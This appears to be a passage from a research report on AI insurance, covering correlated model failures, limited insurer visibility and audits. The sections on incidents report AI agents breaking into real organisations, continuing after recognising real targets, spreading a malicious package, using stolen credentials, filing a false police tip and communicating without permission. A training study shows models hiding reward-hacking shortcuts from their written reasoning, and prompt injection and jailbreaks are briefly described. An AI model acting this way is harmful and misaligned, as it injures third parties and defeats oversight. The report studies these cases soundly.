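Around 2020, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, became much more frequent and expensive. Cyber insurers raised their prices, and the broker Marsh found that American customers paid 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers also reduced limits and asked for better security, such as a second login step for staff. But they kept selling cover, and prices began to fall in 2023.

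They also tightened their war exclusions after a long dispute over NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and that Western governments attributed to Russia. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. By then Lloyd's had required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from new stand-alone cyber policies.

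The CrowdStrike outage is sometimes taken as proof that cyber insurance can survive a correlated loss. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Another analytics company, CyberCube, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

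The insured share was small partly because many policies paid for lost income only after a waiting period of eight hours or more, and many large companies had high deductibles. CrowdStrike also withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, although some customers needed days to repair their computers. Insurers soon knew what had gone wrong and had little reason to expect more losses from the same update.

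It was also a much smaller shock than the one trade credit insurers faced. Worldwide cyber premiums were about $15 billion a year, so CyberCube's estimate was 3% to 10% of that. In 2008, trade credit claims rose by €2.4 billion, or 46% of that year's premiums. A shock of the same size relative to premiums would cost cyber insurers about $7 billion, more than four times CyberCube's highest estimate.

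The ransomware losses were heavier, but they came from many separate attacks over several years, which gave insurers time to raise prices at each renewal. NotPetya struck many companies at once, but most of its insured losses fell on property policies. So cyber insurers have not yet faced a correlated loss large enough to test whether they would keep offering cover. Even the most destructive attacks might not test this, because the insurers' new war exclusions would leave customers to bear much of the cost.

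### Existing claims and future cover

| Case | Trigger | How cover narrowed | Notice | Claims from earlier harm | Return of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US liability, 1985–86 | Heavy losses; less reinsurance | Non-renewals, some cancellations, new policy forms | Often at renewal | Paid or litigated under old policies | About two years; pollution much longer |
| Airline war liability, 2001 | Terrorist attacks | Cancellation; $50 million replacement limit | 7 days | Still covered | $1 billion policies within about six months |
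| Hormuz, 2026 | War with Iran | Cancellation, then approval for each voyage | 72 hours, later 24 | Still covered | Within days, at a much higher price |
| Communicable disease, 2020 | COVID-19 | New exclusions | At renewal | Explicit cover paid; other claims litigated | Mostly still excluded |
| Cyber, from about 2020 | Ransomware; NotPetya dispute | Higher prices, lower limits, war exclusions | At renewal | Mostly paid; some war exclusion disputes | Market never closed |

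In all of these cases insurers remained responsible for harm that their policies already covered, although some customers had to go to court to be paid. The cuts applied to later harm or later policies. Insurers could leave fastest where contracts allowed cancellation at short notice, and they soon offered cover in those lines again. The longest gaps were in pollution and pandemic cover, where insurers had trouble estimating the next loss or spreading it among enough customers.

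The crisis of 1985 and 1986 is probably a closer precedent for AI than trade credit in 2008, because it involved ordinary liability policies that insurers mostly had to honour until renewal. But the comparison could make AI cover look safer than it is, because most companies in 1985 had occurrence policies, whereas many AI companies have claims-made policies. Under a claims-made policy, a new exclusion can also remove cover for earlier mistakes.

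## Whether AI failures would strike many insured firms at once

No AI failure has yet hit half of an insurer's customers at once, as the shared shock did in the hypothetical portfolio. To judge whether one could, we need to distinguish an error in a model's output from a loss that an insurer has to pay, because a flaw can spread to thousands of companies without giving anyone grounds to sue them.

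### What makes losses correlated

Two companies' AI losses are positively correlated if the chance that both have a paid claim in the same year is higher than their separate chances multiplied together. If each company has a 1% chance of a paid claim each year and the claims are independent, both will have one in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. If all their claims come from a shared flaw that always affects both, this rises to once in 100 years.

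Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let q be the yearly chance of a shared event, and suppose the event raises company A's chance of a paid claim by a, and company B's by b. If nothing else links the two companies, the covariance of their claims is

q(1 − q) × a × b

Here a and b measure paid claims, not errors. If a flaw affects both companies' models but leaves B's chance of a claim unchanged, b is zero, so the flaw adds no correlation.

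### Five shared causes

| Shared cause | Who is exposed | Likely insured loss | Would changing models help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one widely used model | Its deployers | Liability for wrong outputs | Yes, for later outputs |
| Errors common to different models | Deployers with similar tasks | Liability for wrong outputs | Only partly |
| Failure of a cloud or software supplier | Its customers | Mostly lost income | Not if the new model depends on the same supplier |
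| One attack that works on many systems | Users of vulnerable systems | Data breaches, theft, lost income | Only if the new model resists the attack |
| Court ruling against a common practice | Everyone who followed the practice | Liability, including for past conduct | No |

The first cause gets the most attention because few companies supply the leading models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o, then a leading model, more agreeable. It reversed the update a week later because many users found the model sycophantic.

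*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from several vendors does not help if they all build on the same model. The paper is about the models insurers themselves use, and warns that a change to a shared model could prompt several insurers to revise their cover at the same time. Insurers' withdrawals could therefore become correlated too.

Cloud computing is also concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of it, according to Trout and colleagues. But an outage mainly costs customers their own income. When Guy Carpenter and CyberCube modelled a long outage at a major cloud provider, lost income and related costs made up 92% of the insured loss (Carrier Management, 2019). The CrowdStrike outage caused this kind of loss. Such events threaten cyber insurance more than liability insurance.

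An attacker could also reuse one method against many companies. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI agent that reads it may follow them. Researchers have built injections that spread from agent to agent, and "universal jailbreaks" that get many models to ignore their safety rules. Trout and colleagues found only demonstrations of such attacks, none of which had caused a major loss.

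AI can also make ordinary hacking more frequent. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, the Casualty Actuarial Society suggested that actuaries revisit their assumptions about how often shared suppliers such as Amazon's cloud service would fail. It noted that yearly insured losses from ransomware had grown from $500 million in 2019 to $4–6 billion in 2025.

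A court ruling can create losses even if every model works as its developer intended. For this reason, *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube framework by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, treats legal exposure as a separate family of events. One of its examples is the lawsuit in which authors accused Anthropic of training its models on pirated books, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Another is Thomson Reuters' case against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. In September 2026 a US appeals court held that this was not fair use, the exception to copyright that permits some copying, though it distinguished the tool from generative AI.

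Companies that deploy AI face the same risk. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that AI used in hiring discriminated by age. If a court found a common screening practice unlawful, employers who had followed it for years could all face claims over past decisions, whichever model they used and even if they then changed the practice.

Such cases usually take years, so insurers would have time to add exclusions before the final ruling. The exclusions would protect insurers, but their customers could lose claims-made cover even for past decisions.

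### Experiments on shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make different mistakes. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

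Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A deployer or insurer could easily assume, wrongly, that such a pair would fail independently.

However, random choice is a weak comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) accounted for this by predicting each model's answers from its general ability and the difficulty of each question and answer option, then measuring the correlation that remained. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

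This adjustment can also hide shared errors. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them looked like noise, because the method treated any question that most of these models missed as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. The researchers could not tell whether the models in their main dataset were independent or so alike that the method missed their correlation.

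When two customers' models fail and cause covered losses, the insurer pays whether the models share a flaw or the task was too hard for both. It therefore has less reason than a researcher to care which explanation is right. The explanation matters more for prevention, since switching to another model can avoid a flaw but won't help with a task that every model fails.

Insurers also need to know how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this using 67 models from 21 providers. Every model missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

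Correlations between pairs of models may not show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and any two of them miss exactly one question in common. All three might miss the same question, and each might also miss one that the other two get right. Or each pair might share a different question, in which case the three never fail together. The correlations between pairs are identical in both cases. Chen compares the problem to the pricing of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by many loans, for which ordinary correlations also understated extreme joint losses.

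Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how much structure two models' answers share by measuring how well a compression program could shrink the answers together. They then picked groups of five models whose answers shared little structure. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

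Agents that use the same model are much more likely to fail together than agents that use different models. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), the failures of agents sharing a model had a correlation as high as 0.92. At that correlation, two agents that each fail 10% of the time would fail together about 9.3% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Substituting a different model reduced the correlation in all six comparisons. Using a model from another vendor had no clear extra benefit, but the experiment tested only one alternative from the same vendor and one from another.

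### From test questions to insured losses

In a test, every model gets the same question, whereas insured companies mostly use their models for different things. A hospital's model and a lender's model might both get the same maths problem wrong, but neither company is likely to ask it. Shared weaknesses are more dangerous when many companies need the same answer. If a tax rule changed and several models kept applying the old one, hundreds of accountants could give their clients the same bad advice.

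Hiring is another case where companies ask their models similar questions. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, and rejection alone does not give anyone a legal claim. But if the models shared an unlawful bias, the same people could have claims against many employers.

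Forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Companies that use these models for the same forecast would therefore gain little from choosing different ones.

Companies that do similar work with the same tools do not necessarily produce uniform results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants seemed to standardise the style of code written for data science competitions, while competitors' overall approaches remained varied. This is somewhat reassuring about shared design mistakes, but less so about security, because different programs can still contain the same vulnerable code.

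Test results also give little indication of when failures would occur. If models got 2% of tax questions wrong every year, insurers could eventually learn the cost and include it in premiums. Insurers have more to fear from a sudden change that affects many customers, such as a faulty update or a new attack. A constant error rate could have a similar effect if nobody noticed the errors for years and one successful lawsuit then prompted many others.

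Many failures do not always mean many insured losses, either. In July 2026 hundreds of agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing at OpenAI. Tieman and Markou note that few of the agents refused. But they were all working for one company, so an insurer would have seen a single policyholder with a serious problem.

### Published loss scenarios

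Insurers and brokers have described many ways AI could cause losses, but they have published few estimates of the cost. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members about possible AI losses and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. It had enough answers to analyse four scenarios. It scored each for plausibility and size of loss, then multiplied the two scores to get an overall impact out of 25.

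| Scenario | Plausibility (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction stops a company's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Faulty AI-designed product needs a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

For wrong professional advice, 58% of the underwriters thought a loss might reach the full policy limit. But no scenario had more than about 19 responses, and the underwriters had little claims data, so their answers were opinions. They also judged the size of a loss under one policy, not how many policies might be hit together.

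The best-known estimate of the cost of a shared technology failure concerns a cyberattack, not AI. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated in 2023 that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This was a weighted average of three levels of severity, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023). It measures lost output, and cyber insurance would cover only a small portion of that, so we can't use it to estimate what a comparable AI failure would cost insurers.

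Trout and colleagues come closer to a figure for insured losses, judging that AI catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers and reinsurers but not exceed their capacity. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, so has an interest in showing that the risk is insurable. They did not derive the figure from a loss model, and in the same report they urge modelling firms to start building AI catastrophe scenarios.

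Specialist AI policies would be unlikely to produce a loss that large. Trout and colleagues put the limits on these policies in the tens of millions of dollars. If each policy had a $25 million limit, 800 companies would have to exhaust their cover before insurers lost $20 billion. But Trout and colleagues also report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover in other policies. An insurer could therefore have a large correlated loss without having sold AI insurance.

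Members of Guy Carpenter's cyber team argued that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They still expected AI to make cyber events more frequent and more severe. Their argument is more convincing for outages and hacking, where AI adds to existing dependencies, than for errors by a single model to which many companies have delegated decisions.

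### Updates and backup suppliers

Developers replace their models often, so a flaw may not last long enough to harm many people. Trout and colleagues contrast this with toxic substances, whose harm can build up for years before anyone files a claim. Developers also offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another developer ready.

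A backup model is most useful in an outage, because the failure is obvious. If the main model is giving plausible but wrong answers, a company may not discover the problem for months. Switching to the backup then prevents further harm but does not cancel claims for harm already done. Frequent updates can also introduce flaws that quickly reach many customers.

Leung and colleagues suggest that their concern about shared models would prove excessive if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses to insured companies without disrupting the insurance market. Such a failure might show that updates, backups and differences in use had kept most of the losses small.

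### One flaw at a hospital, a lender and a retailer

Suppose a hospital, a lender and a retailer all use the same AI model. The developer updates it in March, and for a month the new version ignores the last pages of 1% of the documents it reads (these numbers are invented).

| | Hospital | Lender | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarising patient records | Screening loan applications | Answering questions about warranties |
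| Outputs in the month | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that staff correct in time | 190 | 40 | 0 |
| People who suffer harm or lose money | 1 | 60 | 300 |
| Compensation owed | $900,000 | Probably none | $30,000 |
| Deductible | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Insurer pays | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |

The model fails at the same rate in all three companies, but only one of its 1,300 wrong outputs leads to an insurance payment. At the hospital, doctors notice most of the omissions, but one patient receives a drug despite an allergy listed on the last page. The patient sues, and the hospital's malpractice insurer pays.

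The lender wrongly refuses 60 people. In the United States, applicants refused by mistake are not usually entitled to damages, although discrimination or misleading reasons for a refusal can be unlawful. Courts may treat other wrong refusals differently. UnitedHealth, for example, faces a lawsuit alleging that an algorithm led it to deny care to members of its health plans. Unlike loan applicants, those members already had a contract with the company.

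The retailer's chatbot promises repairs that its warranties exclude, and the retailer honours 300 of these promises at $100 each. Refusing would be risky, because a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had invented. But the $30,000 total is below the deductible. Even a larger loss might not be covered, because wrong warranty promises can fall outside ordinary cyber and liability policies (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*).

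An insurer with 200 customers like this hospital, however, would pay $160 million for a single month's flaw if each had one such claim. If the 200 customers were divided equally among hospitals, lenders and retailers, it would pay about $53 million. The number of customers using a model is therefore a poor guide to correlated losses unless the insurer also knows what they use it for.

The contracts between developers and deployers also affect who pays. If the hospitals could recover their losses from the developer, the developer's insurer would pay, up to its policy limit. But Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that these contracts often limit the developer's liability. The losses then stay with the deployers and are spread across many policies.

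A court ruling could make the lender the most expensive of the three. Suppose an appeals court decided that lenders owed $1,000 to every applicant they had screened with AI without telling them. This lender would owe $10 million for March alone, including for applications the model had handled correctly. An insurer covering 50 similar lenders, each with a $10 million limit, could lose $500 million unless its policies excluded such claims. This could happen even if the lenders used 50 different models and none of them had a flaw.

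## What insurers can see of a failing buyer and of a failing AI system

An insurer can respond to a shared flaw only after it learns about it. If the 200 hospitals' policies in the earlier example had expired at the end of March, before anyone noticed the missing pages, the insurer would have renewed them all on its usual terms.

Observability is how well an insurer can see risk rising before a loss, the loss when it happens, and its cause and extent afterwards. An insurer may see some of these well and others badly. Earthquake insurers, for example, get almost no warning, but the earthquake itself is obvious, and engineers can soon estimate the damage.

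| | Failing buyer | Failing AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Late payments, weak accounts, news reports | Errors and odd behaviour, recorded mostly in the developer's or deployer's own logs |
| The loss | A public insolvency, or an invoice still unpaid after the waiting period | May go unnoticed for months, even by the people harmed |
| Cause | Rarely affects what the insurer owes | Often decides who pays and whether others are at risk |
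| Extent | The unpaid invoices | Unknown until someone finds everyone affected |

### A buyer running out of money

A company short of cash usually starts paying its bills late, and its suppliers are the first to know. A large trade credit insurer covers many suppliers to the same buyer, so it can hear about late payments from several at once. It also reads the buyer's accounts and follows the news. This information was enough for insurers to cut cover on Woolworths in stages, over several months, before the chain collapsed.

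Insurers' information about a buyer can be out of date or misleading. A private company in Britain has nine months after its financial year ends to file accounts, so the newest public figures can cover a year that began 21 months earlier. A buyer can also hide its problems by paying its insured suppliers on time and letting other debts build up.

The loss is much easier to see. An insolvency has a public date, and if a buyer is late, the insurer can check whether it has paid by the end of the waiting period. Unless the buyer disputes the goods, the insurer owes the same amount whether a recession, bad management or a fire caused the failure. It only has to add up the unpaid invoices, and Euler Hermes could soon tell investors roughly how much Woolworths' failure would cost it.

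### What underwriters know about their customers' AI

Liability insurers know much less about how their customers use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in 2025, many found the questions hard to answer because, the association explained, insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI". They often don't know whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business, and they collect little data about it when setting a policy's terms.

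Yet the underwriters were fairly confident in their customers. In 71% of responses, they thought it at least somewhat likely that customers tested their AI in realistic conditions, and they called customers' risk management inadequate in only 18%. For wrong professional advice, 89% thought risk management was adequate, although 33% did not know whether adequate testing took place. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought risk management was adequate without knowing whether customers had tested their AI adequately.

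The underwriters may be right about their customers, but they cannot check without data. Trade credit insurers were similarly trusting before 2008.

Insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run, how they use them, or whether the controls they claim to have exist. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. As a result, an insured company might take less care, and the companies with the riskiest AI will be the keenest to buy cover.

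A questionnaire helps an insurer only for a while. A company might describe its AI model accurately when it applies for a policy in January, but the developer may have replaced that model twice by June.

### Harm that took months to find

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The search found that its AI model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, first in April. Claude was supposed to attack fictional targets, but a setup mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

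The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August in a test run it had not checked, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found no other incident as serious as these four.

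The people concerned in a milder incident also learned of it only months later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

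The last column below shows how much of an insurer's business would have come up for renewal during each delay, if its annual policies expired evenly through the year.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found out, and when | Delay | Policies renewed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months | 58% |
| Earliest of the other three break-ins | April 2026 | Anthropic, in late July | About 3 months | 25% |
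| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | Philadelphia police, on 7 October | 81 days | 22% |

All of these incidents happened at a developer, not at a paying customer. A bank's customers would probably complain sooner than an organisation that does not know an AI model has been in its systems. Anthropic may also have known about the false tip for some time before it told the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of that case and similar ones as minimal, and people have less reason to look for incidents that do not hurt them.

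But the table includes only incidents that someone eventually found, and it took one of the world's best-equipped AI companies to find them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says almost no other developer could have run such a search. A hospital or a small lender would have little chance of running one.

Sometimes a company sees a warning but does not act on it. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that a team at OpenAI had noticed its models communicating without permission in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This was a warning sign much like a late payment, but suppliers report late payments to the insurer because they want to be paid, and nobody outside OpenAI could have reported what the team saw.

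### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor could read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from the safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had examined a small training run that penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without doing the task as intended.

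During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

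The run was not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence as long as developers do not penalise it. But an insurer would have to rely on the developer's word that it had not done so, and a developer could apply such a penalty without meaning to hide anything.

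### Cause and extent

Anthropic's break-ins had several possible causes. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. The organisations it broke into were open to basic attacks, for instance because they used weak passwords. If those organisations had claimed compensation, their insurers and those of Anthropic and Irregular could each have argued that another party should pay.

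Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers want). This distinction would matter more to an insurer than the size of the loss. A wrongly configured test endangers only its targets, but a tendency to keep attacking real systems could cause harm wherever someone used the model for similar work, giving the insurer reason to worry about many other customers.

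The extent of a loss can also be hard to predict from the failure that caused it. In another test, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

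CSIS compares four AI losses or claims, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to AI that confidently generates false content, but this overstates how similar they are. The copyright case concerned pirated books, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a deepfake of its executives. Much of the range therefore comes from comparing different kinds of event. Insurers could narrow it by recording causes consistently, but only when someone has established the cause.

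### What one loss says about every other user

Suppose an insurer covers several companies that use the same AI model. With invented numbers, there is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden flaw. If it does, each user has a 30% chance of a loss during the year, and if it does not, each has a 1% chance. Before any claims, the expected loss rate for each user is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.58%

The insurer then learns that one particular user has had a loss. This was much more likely if the model is flawed, so the chance of a flaw rises to

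(0.02 × 0.30) ÷ (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 38%

Every other user's expected loss rate is now 0.38 × 30% + 0.62 × 1%, or about 12%. If the insurer covers 200 other users and each loss would cost $1 million, its expected claims from them have risen from $3.2 million to $24 million, even though nothing about those companies has changed.

A late payment has a much narrower effect. Suppose a buyer has a 2% chance of failing this year, and 60% of buyers that are about to fail pay late, compared with 10% of the rest. One late payment raises this buyer's chance of failing to about 11%. A buyer in another business still has close to a 2% chance, so the insurer can cut one credit limit and leave the others alone. The insurer learns much about the rest of a sector only when many buyers in it pay late together, as it did with retailers in 2008.

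The jump to 12%, however, depends on the insurer knowing nothing about how the other users are doing. News that they are fine can outweigh the claim. An insurer with 200 users should expect about two losses a year even if the model works perfectly, so a first claim from a group that large need not alarm it.

| What the insurer knows | Chance of a flaw | Expected loss rate for another user |
|---|---|---|
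| Nothing yet | 2% | 1.6% |
| One user had a loss; no news of any others | 38% | 12% |
| Two users had losses; no news of any others | 95% | 29% |
| One user in 5 had a loss over a full year | 13% | 4.8% |
| One user in 20 had a loss over a full year | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Nineteen unharmed users give the insurer less reason to suspect a flaw than it had at the start, but only if they would have noticed and reported any loss by now. If harm takes seven months to surface, a spring without reported losses is very weak evidence about the other users, and the insurer's estimate stays much closer to the 38% than to the 0.1%.

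### Early cuts, late cuts and exclusions

In 2008, trade credit insurers could often see which buyers were in trouble and withdraw cover on those buyers first. An AI insurer would usually lack the information to identify its riskiest customers, even at renewal, when it is free to refuse them.

After the first claims, the same insurer has good reason to cut cover widely, because in the example all the remaining users of the model look equally dangerous. An insurer that knew who used the model could at least limit its cuts to them. Suppose instead that it knows a fifth of its 1,000 customers use the model, but not which ones. Its expected loss rate across all of them rises from 1.6% to 3.7%, so it would need to more than double its prices for everyone or exclude AI from every policy. If it raised prices, the companies that knew they used another model might leave, and those most at risk would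 stay.

How long such a withdrawal lasted would depend on whether the cause of the losses could be found. The cause of the CrowdStrike outage was known within hours, and insurers kept selling cover. If a developer could show that it had found and removed a flaw, users' expected loss rate would fall back towards 1%. If nobody could explain the losses, even insurers with plenty of capital might reasonably suspect other models too.

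An insurer can avoid all of this by excluding AI from the start, as many American insurers now have permission to do. Exclusion is more attractive when AI systems are hard to observe, but it isn't inevitable. Cyber insurers sold cover despite similar uncertainty because customers paid well for it. But an ordinary liability policy that does not mention AI earns the insurer no extra premium for the risk, so the insurer gives up little by excluding it. The difficulty of observing AI systems is therefore a stronger reason for exclusions in ordinary policies than in policies written specifically for AI.

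### Whether logs and audits could make AI easier to observe

In principle, an insurer could know far more about an AI system than about a private company's finances. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had identified the first three break-ins by the next day. The transcripts recorded the models' actions and much of their reasoning, so they showed why the models acted as they did more clearly than any set of accounts shows why a buyer stopped paying. In one run, Claude wrote that uploading the package would be wrong if the internet connection were real, and then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

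A shared model also helps auditors, because they need to examine it only once. Suppose an audit finds the hidden flaw in the example 60% of the time and wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound models.

| Result of the audit | Chance of a flaw | Expected loss rate for each user |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2% | 1.6% |
| Pass | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Fail | 20% | 6.7% |

One audit of an AI model changes the insurer's estimate of the risk for every user of that model before anybody has suffered a loss. A trade credit insurer would have to review 200 companies to learn as much about 200 buyers. However, an auditor who misses a flaw misleads every insurer that relies on the audit about all the model's users at once. An audit also applies only to the version the auditor tested.

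The more immediate problem for insurers is getting access to the developer's records. Casar complained that Anthropic had refused to release its logs to members of Congress, so nobody outside the company could test its assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic had reasons to withhold the logs, including protecting the organisations its models had attacked, and it agreed to give METR access for an independent review. An insurer has more leverage than a member of Congress because it can refuse to sell a policy, but it usually insures the deployer, and the developer holds many of the records.

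*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways for insurers to use that leverage. They can monitor customers, set individual prices, require particular safety practices, and refuse to pay when a customer breaks the terms. But Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, also cites research in which insurers encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Liability insurers have an obvious motive to encourage hiding information, since a frank record of an AI model's errors could help someone sue their customer.

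CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify companies' AI controls against auditable standards. It points out that cyber insurance developed without such a system, so insurers became better at pricing risky customers than at making them safer. It also wants the US government to run a database of AI incidents, modelled on the system aviation staff use to report safety problems. This would be the cheapest of its proposals, and it would start to give insurers the figures they lack on how often losses occur and how much they cost.

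A database would help most with losses that recur. Insurers would also need to know how many companies used each model without trouble because, as in the example, one loss among five users is a much higher loss rate than one among 20. A company can report only what it has found, and according to The Next Web, legal duties to report incidents begin when the company knows about them. Even a strict reporting law would not have revealed the January break-in before August.

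Companies with claims-made policies already have one reason to report problems early, because a notice of circumstances protects their cover. If several deployers report problems with the same model, their insurer may learn of a shared flaw before the first lawsuit. Insurers could pool these notices, as they could pool audits, though policyholders would probably want a promise that the notices would not reach plaintiffs' lawyers.

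Better information would make insurers more willing to sell AI cover, but it would also help them withdraw it early, as they did with Woolworths. An insurer that knew a model had failed an audit could refuse to renew the policies of all the model's users before any of them had been sued. Without the audit, it would have renewed those policies and paid the first claims.

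## The cover AI developers and deployers can buy in 2026

How much cover insurers could withdraw after an AI failure depends on how much they have sold. The largest developers have far less insurance than they might need. Many deployers are better protected, though often only because their ordinary policies do not mention AI.

### Developers' limits

The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (October 2025) that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower, and no newer public figure seems to have resolved the discrepancy.

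Even the higher figure is small next to the claims developers face. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not pay for all of the settlement. According to the economics site EconoFact, it is unclear how much Anthropic had to pay from its own funds.

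Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. He said they could not afford a provider's mistake that turned into "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". An insurer that covered both a developer and its customers could face claims from all of them over the same flaw.

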